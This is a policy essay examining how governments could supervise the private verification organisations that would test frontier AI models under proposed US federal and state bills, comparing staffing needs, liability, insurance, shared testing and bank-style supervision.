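Other work would be urgent. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk also has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development or use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, much as FAA managers overruled their own specialists.

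A developer can challenge a suspension at a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify it. Someone in the department would have to defend a technical judgment against the company that built the model, possibly with only the IVO's evidence. Before making the formal finding for a final order, the Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment if the department has published relevant methods. This requirement is sensible, but a department short of experts could avoid it by publishing no methods.

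### Powers without testers

The Under Secretary would have considerable power to obtain information. Developers and IVOs would have to keep full assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years and provide them on request. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings", to see whether a developer has fixed a problem, or to follow up on an incident. These powers would give the Under Secretary a legal basis for back-checks.

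But IVOs would do the repeat testing. The bill gives them access to a developer's systems and staff, while its section on assessments gives the Under Secretary's own testers no such right. The developer would presumably pay for an extra assessment, which would help an office with little money. The Under Secretary would still need someone who could choose which tests to repeat and make sense of a disagreement.

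The clause also doesn't require a different IVO to repeat the work, so an official would have to insist on one. An IVO checking its own work has little reason to find mistakes. If only three IVOs had licences, a rival might look hard for errors in the hope of winning the client, or go easy because its own work could be checked next. Gujarat's back-checkers came from engineering colleges rather than rival audit firms.

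The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after making any of six findings. An ordinary auditor could discover that an IVO had misdescribed its plan, ignored it or lost its independence from the AI industry. Another of the findings, which California dropped from SB 813, is that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete, and officials could hardly judge that without knowing which methods still work.

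Losing its licence is nearly the only penalty an IVO faces. The section's fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply to developers. The bill gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct and would need clear and convincing evidence.

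Even that exception doesn't apply to an IVO that met its legal obligations and followed the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations, which makes bad guidance more harmful. If the office hurriedly recommended an easy test for cyberattacks, an IVO could run it, miss a danger that a better tester would have found, and owe the victims nothing.

The immunity has a reasonable purpose. A small testing company that could owe billions after one mistake might never apply for a licence, or might fail every model to protect itself. But the weaker the penalties, the better the supervisor must be at detecting laxity. If laxity saves an IVO $2 million a year and its business is worth $20 million, the supervisor can deter it only if the IVO's chance of losing its licence is more than 10 percentage points higher when it is lax than when it is careful. If the IVO could keep half its business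 without a licence by selling private tests, the difference would have to exceed 20 points.

Khan considers liability central to OpenAI's separate proposal for a federal law, because liability for severe harms would give the proposal's other obligations consequences. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to IVOs but not to developers, so a developer could still have reason to want a thorough assessment. It would have less reason if a favourable report helped it in court or if it thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

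Congress would get a yearly report from GAO, its audit office, on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. GAO could warn that there were too few IVOs or that they depended too much on the industry, but the bill doesn't require GAO to check whether the IVOs' assessments are correct.

### The $100 million that disappeared

Obernolte and Trahan had earlier proposed a better-resourced supervisor. Their discussion draft of 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), gave most of the work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would have formally established CAISI within the Department of Commerce, under a director appointed by the Secretary.

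The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It also allowed the centre to pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale, which has a maximum a little below $200,000, and gave it wider powers to charge fees. The July text contains none of these provisions. Under it, the Under Secretary receives fees from developers only to cover the cost of registering them.

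The loss of the $100 million probably matters less than the loss of the special pay. Authorising money doesn't provide it, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the $100 million in its yearly spending bills and could have chosen a smaller amount. It could also fund the new Under Secretary in those bills. But an office that can't offer competitive salaries may be unable to hire the people it needs, even if it has the budget.

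Supervising the IVOs could cost far less than $100 million. Suppose the office re-tests two of six developers itself, at 20,000 hours each, and reviews three IVOs, at 3,000 hours each. That would take 49,000 hours a year, or about 31 people, and cost about $15 million at $500,000 per person. The $100 million would also have had to pay for CAISI's other work, such as guidelines on protecting models from attacks and tampering.

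The six developers could easily pay for this, since $15 million split among them is $2.5 million each. The IVO requirement covers only companies whose AI spending averages at least $3.3 billion a year, so the fee would be less than 0.1% of that spending. Congress already funds the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, largely through fees on public companies.

Supporters of the July bill want most of the expertise to be outside government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that nobody can write perfect rules for a technology that changes this quickly, and that a competitive market of verifiers will work better if the verifiers are accountable for results. This is a fair reason not to hire hundreds of government testers. But Freedman also wants verifiers that the government can count on, and officials need some way to identify them.

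Supporters could also point to a separate bill from Obernolte. It would write CAISI into law, and a House panel advanced it on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Lawmakers were also looking to authorise funding for the centre. A draft from that week by the House Science Committee (2026) would set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, within 60 days.

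That money might not reach the office that licenses IVOs, because the July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI. The Department of Commerce could end up with its model-testing experts in a different office from the one that has to judge the IVOs. The two offices could share staff, but the act doesn't require them to.

CAISI has staffing problems too. In mid-2026 it lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, who had joined its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, as head of AI safety in 2024. Giving CAISI the licensing work would still save time, because it already evaluates models and a new Under Secretary would start with no staff.

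### The revised bill and its rivals

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which appeared in late 2026, still relies on IVOs, under a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, and sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a developer's obligations depend more on what its IVO demands, so the supervisor's judgment of the IVO matters more.

The revised bill wouldn't override stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in auditing, independent verification and several related areas. It has also lost its Republican co-leader, Obernolte, at least for now. He isn't formally a sponsor, though Trahan says talks with him continue.

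Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with IVOs doing the testing. If six companies each released three major models a year, officials would make 18 decisions, or about one every three weeks. Releases don't arrive at regular intervals, and a developer would be waiting for each decision. An office can take months to judge a licence applicant, but for these decisions it would need staff who can quickly spot a weak test report. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so officials are presumably making some of these judgments already.

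The SAFE AI Act would require the most expertise inside government. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and have since produced a discussion draft. Placing eight government evaluators inside each of six companies would require 48 people and cost $24 million a year at $500,000 each. The government would probably find it harder to recruit 48 good evaluators than to pay them.

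Direct testing would keep officials in practice better than reading IVOs' reports would. FAA engineers came to understand Boeing's designs less well partly because they were no longer involved in the work. But evaluators who spent every day at one company might come to share its views, so the government would have to rotate them or have other staff repeat some of their tests.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. Someone would have to predict how much an increase in computing power, or a new training method, would improve a model. That takes knowledge of how to build frontier models, which a supervisor of private regulators mostly doesn't need.

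Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. But CAISI could use the time to hire and train evaluators, and the first IVO under the July FRONTIER Act could take just as long to start work.

### States with even less to work with

Virginia's legislature replaced a licensing bill with a study of whether any state agency could run such a scheme, due on 1 November 2026. A staff study in November 2025 had already examined the technical capacity of the state attorney general's office.

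This order is better than California's, where legislators kept changing the supervisor as they rewrote SB 813. A state without a suitable agency could build one, but that would be expensive for a scheme that might cover only a few companies.

Ohio's HB 628 would put the attorney general in charge of licensing, with help from an advisory council. This resembles the first version of SB 813, which critics faulted for assigning a technical review to an office of lawyers. A council could supply some of the missing technical knowledge, depending on who sat on it and how often they met. But if an IVO challenged the denial of a license, the attorney general's staff would have to defend a technical decision they might not fully understand.

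At the federal level, the July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general choose to receive the IVOs' assessments and sue developers for fines. With more officials reviewing the evidence, one might notice a problem that federal officials missed. But the attorneys general would still need someone who could tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one.

States would also compete for the same specialists. If four states and the federal government each hired only five experienced testers, they would need 25, probably to oversee many of the same IVOs. They could save effort by accepting each other's licences, but one lenient state could then weaken the standard for everyone, as a lenient authority could when supervising Europe's notified bodies.

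The table compares the three federal bills with the two state laws that have passed.

| Scheme | Supervisor | Main tasks | Staff and money | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Write rules, license IVOs, receive assessments and incident reports | No budget or special hiring powers; fees only for the developer register (the June draft had $100 million a year and special pay) | Can order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings |
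| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Department of Commerce | Approve advanced models before release | Would need staff who can judge test reports quickly | Relies on IVOs for testing |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | CAISI, with the Secretary of Commerce | Set safety standards, test models, limit the growth of capabilities | Would need evaluators inside each company | Government tests models itself |
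| California's SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Write rules and designate IVOs | Existing agency with outside working groups; no required permanent testers | May be able to have outsiders try out applicants' methods |
| Connecticut's pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Approve up to five IVOs and evaluate the pilot | Existing department; no required permanent testers | Can revoke approval if an IVO's process is ineffective |

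## Ways to supervise with less expertise in government

A supervisor that can't hire enough testers can try to design the scheme so that it needs less expertise. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors gave them less reason to be lenient, without requiring officials to learn anything new about pollution. Most of the other proposals rely on people outside the supervisor's office to notice poor work or to pay for it.

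### Complaints from rivals and employees

Private regulators understand each other's work better than most officials could. A regulator that loses a client to a rival may know that the rival skips a difficult test, and it has a commercial reason to report it. A regulator's employee may know that colleagues invented results. Either can give the supervisor information that would otherwise take months of testing to find.

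The supervisor still has to decide whether a complaint is right. If a rival supplies a jailbreak for a certified model, an official can try it. If an employee reports that a test never took place, an ordinary auditor can ask for the computer logs. But judging a complaint that the tests were too easy requires a tester who can say what a reasonable test would have been.

Rivals may also complain just to win business. Suppose one in five private regulators is lax, and rivals complain about 90 percent of the lax ones and 30 percent of the good ones. Then 43 percent of the regulators that attract complaints are lax. Back-checks that follow complaints would find a lax regulator about twice as often as random back-checks would. But a supervisor that punished regulators based on complaints alone would punish more good regulators than lax ones.

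If there are only three or four private regulators, the bigger problem may be that they don't report each other's failures. Each takes shortcuts of its own and may not want to provoke the others into exposing them. Employees can be just as reluctant to report problems. Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf withheld from the agency that a test pilot had been slow to respond to MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system. Legal protection or rewards might persuade more employees to speak up, but a government official would still have to evaluate what they reported.

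Developers might also complain about lax regulators if they had to share the cost of each other's disasters. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that such shared liability would give each company a direct stake in the safety of the whole industry. A developer would then have a reason to object when a competitor hired a lax regulator, and its staff would know enough to recognize the problem. But the developer might keep quiet if it used the same regulator.

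### Watching where developers go

Developers probably learn quickly which private regulator is easiest to satisfy. A supervisor can use that knowledge by tracking which developers change regulators and which ones they switch to.

Suppose there are eight private regulators, and 100 of 1,000 developers switch regulators in a year. If the developers chose at random, each regulator would gain 12 or 13 clients. A regulator that gains 30 may simply be cheaper or faster, which the market is supposed to reward. The supervisor can learn more by checking which developers moved. If 40 of the 100 had recently failed an assessment, a regulator that was just cheaper or faster should have about 12 of them among its 30 new clients. If it has 25, the supervisor has a good reason to send back-checkers, though the regulator may turn out to specialise in helping developers fix their problems. A statistician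 can make this comparison without knowing how to test a model.

This method is almost useless at the frontier, where there might be only one switch between regulators a year among six developers. It also fails if all the private regulators are equally lax, because no developer has a reason to switch.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to make developers avoid lax regulators. Developers could choose to have a licensed private regulator certify them. In return, nobody could sue them over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a government commission revoked the regulator's licence, all of its clients, including the careful ones, would lose this protection.

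The threat works only if the commission can find out which regulators are lax. If a lenient regulator saves a developer $10 million a year and losing the protection would cost it $200 million, the developer has a financial reason to avoid that regulator only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 5 percent. In Ball's example, the commission acts after a model has caused major harm. That takes less expertise than spotting the laxity beforehand, but it would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. The commission might also hesitate to punish several innocent developers at once. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct.

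### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that insurers should do the job proposed for IVOs. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would pay for harm the developer caused, up to the policy's limit. An insurer that was too lenient with a client would risk its own money. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to do the testing.

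The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct. Weil says officials could do this without judging which models are safe. He cites the precedent of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. Insurers also try to prevent claims after they sell a policy. The Institute for Law & AI cites safety training for drivers and devices that record how people drive.

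Insurance could work well for ordinary harms. Suppose a developer's products lead to $20 million in claims a year, and a careful evaluation costing $5 million would halve them. The insurer would pay for the evaluation because it would save $10 million in claims, and no official would have to understand what the evaluators did.

Now suppose the danger is a disaster that would cost $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and the same $5 million evaluation would halve that chance. The evaluation would save the public an average of $500 million a year. But if the policy pays out at most $300 million, the evaluation would save the insurer an average of only $1.5 million a year, so the insurer does better by skipping it. A limit of that size is realistic. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from an American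 think tank, cites press reports that OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks is capped at about $300 million.

Weil concedes that, for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep "targeted public oversight" for the risks that premiums don't reflect. That oversight would need much the same expertise as supervising IVOs.

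He also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for theft of a model or loss of control over it, but less convincing for bioweapons, because a model that causes very few ordinary insurance claims could still help someone make a toxin.

### Whether insurers can do the job

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Past losses are little help in setting a price because they range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A fault in one widely used model could also hit thousands of policyholders at once, whereas insurers normally rely on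 most customers not suffering losses at the same time.

Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before any losses were on record, and that they can charge more when they have little evidence. He also cites the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which created insurance pools for nuclear reactors that had never melted down. In CSIS's account of the same law, however, private insurers would not cover nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay until the federal government agreed to back them. A similar guarantee for AI might make insurance possible, but it would put public money at risk, so the government would need to know how dangerous the models were.

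CSIS and Weil also disagree about whether IVO licensing or insurance has to come first. CSIS recommends that governments license IVOs because insurers can't see how their customers use AI or whether those customers have safety controls. Weil wants insurers to take over from IVOs, partly because governments would struggle to judge IVOs. Insurers have a strong incentive to find out which testers are good, which favours Weil's plan for ordinary harms. But they would learn partly from claims, and CSIS notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

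Insurance also depends on liability law, since a company that nobody can sue has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. Hadfield and Freedman say insurers need clear liability standards before they can price AI risk. Ball's scheme would weaken insurers' incentives by removing most lawsuits over misuse. Even full liability may not deter every developer. Anton Leicht argues in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that some expect AI to change the world so much that a slow lawsuit hardly matters to them.

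Someone also has to check the insurers. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that insurance is itself a heavily regulated industry. An insurer that charges too little for a rare disaster looks profitable until the disaster happens. To know whether it could pay, an official has to estimate how likely large AI claims are and how many might arrive together. Setting the minimum cover requires the same estimates. Both tasks require some understanding of what AI models can do, even though they look like ordinary financial regulation.

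Catastrophe bonds would solve part of this problem. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put money in a separate legal entity and earn interest, but can lose the money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Because the money is set aside in advance, officials would not have to worry about an insurer's solvency. Someone would still have to define the catastrophe and decide how much money to require.

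*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier companies it covers. The insurer would enforce standards and have the companies review each other's incidents. The reviewers would be some of the best-informed critics available, and they would lose money by being too lenient. But the companies could agree on low standards that suited all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the proposal.

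### Borrowing experts

A supervisor that needs a biologist for only three weeks a year could consult one through an advisory panel instead of hiring one. For longer jobs, it could borrow an employee from a company or university for perhaps a year, an arrangement called a secondment. Secondments are especially useful in AI because seconded staff bring current knowledge, which permanent officials tend to lose.

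Staff on loan will usually go back to their employer, and may not want to annoy it or its clients. Keeping them away from decisions about their own employers would help in a large industry. But if there are only five developers and three private regulators, a tester on loan from one of them would have a conflict of interest in much of the office's work.

A supervisor could borrow some of the safeguards Ball suggests for private regulators. Staff could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, and the law could limit the proportion who had worked in the industry. Each rule reduces the number of qualified people the supervisor can hire. Choosing experts from nonprofits can also be controversial. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most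 good with limited resources and has devoted much attention to AI risk. If a supervisor rejected everyone with ties to either the companies or the movement, it might have few experienced testers left.

An industry-funded body is another possible source of expertise. Thomas (2026) proposes one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. Google and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, have backed similar ideas. Such a body could afford good testers, and the government would have only one organisation to supervise. But the government could not compare the body's results with a rival's, and the body would depend on money from the companies it oversaw.

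Governments can also share the testing. One could specialise in cyberattacks and another in biological weapons, so neither would need a full team in both. The officials would have no clients to please, although they might worry about harming a company from their own country. Sharing is harder when a test relies on classified information. Governments that share a result can still respond to it differently if they tolerate different levels of risk.

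A government could go further and accept licences granted by another country. Hadfield and Clark describe "mutual recognition" regimes, in which one jurisdiction accepts a private regulator's tests from another jurisdiction. Hadfield and Freedman suggest that countries unable to regulate AI themselves could require developers to use an IVO licensed anywhere in a trusted network. This might spare a small country nearly all the expertise that licensing requires. But at least one member of the network has to do the licensing, and the others need a way to notice if it does so badly, as Europe found with its notified bodies.

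### Publishing methods and results

If private regulators had to publish their methods, universities and nonprofits could look for mistakes at no cost to the government. A researcher might notice that a set of biology questions covers only textbook material, or that the testers stopped after a few weak attacks. Ball considers transparency rules an important condition for trusting private governance at all.

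Some of the most useful details are also the most dangerous to publish. A list of biology questions could show an amateur which steps matter, and developers could train their models to pass the published questions. Companies will also object to revealing trade secrets.

Publishing later would avoid some of these problems. A private regulator could publish a digital fingerprint of its test plan before it started work and release the plan a year later, after replacing the questions. Anyone could then check that the regulator hadn't changed the plan after seeing the results. Vetted researchers could read in confidence any tests too dangerous to release.

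Outside researchers can usually test only the public version of a model. If a private regulator tested it with the safeguards off, researchers can't repeat that test without the developer's permission. They also choose topics that interest them, so they may ignore a dull but important assessment. When they find a problem, the private regulator will probably dispute the finding, and the supervisor will need someone who can follow the argument.

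### AI tools for the supervisor

Ball expects advanced AI to become a tool of governance, with systems that write tests and monitor developers automatically. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators of banks using machine learning to check regular samples of transactions. Supervisors could use similar tools to check the private regulators. An AI system could read every test log an IVO submits and flag contradictions with the IVO's report.

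Suppose an IVO submits 1,000 test records, 20 of them faulty. A tool that flags 90 percent of the faulty records and 10 percent of the sound ones would flag 116, 18 of them faulty. Officials could read those 116 instead of all 1,000. They would miss two faulty records, but a small office without the tool might never have read most of the 1,000.

The supervisor can know those error rates only if somebody has tested the tool on records with known faults. Writing good test cases takes people who understand how evaluations go wrong. They would have to keep adding new kinds of fault, because a lax IVO could run its reports through a similar tool and rewrite them until they passed.

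The best AI models come from the companies under assessment. A supervisor that uses AI could compare answers from several developers' models rather than depend on one company's model to judge that company. But models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Hadfield and Freedman for The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, remarked that any system of governance ultimately relies on some people doing key jobs well. When officials use AI tools, one of those jobs is recognizing when a tool is wrong. An official can easily confirm an attack that a tool discovers, but if the tool reports that an IVO's testing was thorough, the official has to trust it or find an expert.

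### The comparison with bank supervision

Ball compares the private governance of AI to bank supervision. Ball argues that AI companies change their products too often for the government to approve each one like a new drug, so someone should continually oversee how the companies manage risk. In the 2025 paper, Ball also prefers regulating whole companies to regulating individual models, noting that developers update their models almost every week.

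Bank examiners can do much of their work without knowing how to run a bank. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on LessWrong, the Federal Reserve mainly checks that a bank has strong processes for identifying and managing its risks, and occasionally examines its data more deeply. An examiner needs to understand accounting, lending, interest rates and enough statistics to question a bank's forecasts. A supervisor of AI regulators could likewise ask how an IVO chose its tests and whether a manager can overrule a tester. People who have audited organisations could do most of this work, leaving the scarce testers free for the deeper examinations.

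Banks have failed often enough for examiners to know what a failing bank looks like. Examiners can also compare a bank's capital with its loans and see how many borrowers have stopped paying. An AI supervisor has no comparable record of catastrophes, and an IVO with excellent procedures may still use a test that misses the danger.

Bank supervisors also miss problems they understand, and their leaders, like the FAA's managers, can waste the expertise they have. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to government experts, attacks a proposal by two Wharton School professors to supervise AI companies as if they were banks. It argues that examiners overlooked a basic error at Silvergate, Signature and First Republic, which had borrowed short-term and lent long-term. Examiners learn about this danger early in their training, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main explanation. In *The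 Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) blames decisions by the Federal Reserve's own board for the conditions that led to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

Banks' use of AI is now testing bank examiners' own methods. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, explain that a supervisor could once read a bank's credit scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for some time. Banks now rent AI models that change continuously. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners already have some usable tools. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies has published questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and a way to sort uses of AI by risk. A checklist like this could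 also help a generalist at an AI supervisor.

Federal banking agencies have been more cautious. They have kept AI agents outside their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says they have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance. In May 2026, two of them also paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks after Anthropic's Mythos model exposed new risks, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson et al., 2026). Its sources said the agencies wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while both sides tested the new technology. The pause shows that a new model can disrupt even an experienced supervisor's routine, though it doesn't prove that the examiners lacked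 skill.

The comparison also supports direct regulation at least as well as it supports outsourcing, because American bank examiners work for the government. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* points out that governments already supervise industries with more expertise than they have, including aviation and nuclear power. In Ball's scheme, private regulators would do the examiners' job, while the government commission would judge whether applicants were technically capable of it. Ball would put the heads of technical agencies on the commission and prefers a federal scheme partly because the federal government has the most relevant expertise. The commission would still need experts, though fewer than a bank supervisor has.

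### Which methods replace the most expertise

The table ranks the methods by how much expertise each could replace if it worked reasonably well. The order is a rough judgment, since nobody has tried most of them on AI regulators.

| Rank | Method | What it could replace | What the supervisor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compulsory insurance | Most of the judgment about ordinary harms | People who can set cover and estimate large AI losses |
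| 2 | Testing shared between governments | Most of each government's testing hours | A few testers who can interpret the results |
| 3 | AI tools | Much of the reading, and perhaps some testing | Experts who can find the tool's mistakes |
| 4 | Bank-style checks of procedures | Some routine testing | Auditors, and testers for deeper examinations |
| 5 | Panels and secondments | Specialists needed only occasionally | Someone who can spot self-interested advice |
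| 6 | Publication | Part of the search for weak methods | Someone who can judge the criticism |
| 7 | Complaints | Part of the work of deciding where to look | Testers to check the harder complaints |
| 8 | Tracking clients who switch | The same, but only in a large market | A statistician, then back-checkers |

For catastrophic risks, shared testing would rank first and insurance near the bottom. Suppose overseeing six frontier developers takes a government 49,000 hours a year, including 40,000 to re-test two of them. If four governments split the re-testing equally, each would need 19,000 hours in total, or about 12 people instead of 31. An AI tool that halved the other 9,000 hours would reduce that by about three more people. The remaining nine or so would still have to cover subjects ranging from toxins to cyberattacks.

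Some of these methods could also make the supervisor less skilled over time. Leicht warns in The Dispatch that private governance gives officials less and less reason to understand AI in detail, and thinks it should go ahead only if governments also expand their own capacity. Shared testing keeps some officials testing models, but insurance does not. A government that leaves ordinary harms to insurers would therefore do well to reassign the testers it no longer needs for those harms to the dangers insurers can't cover.
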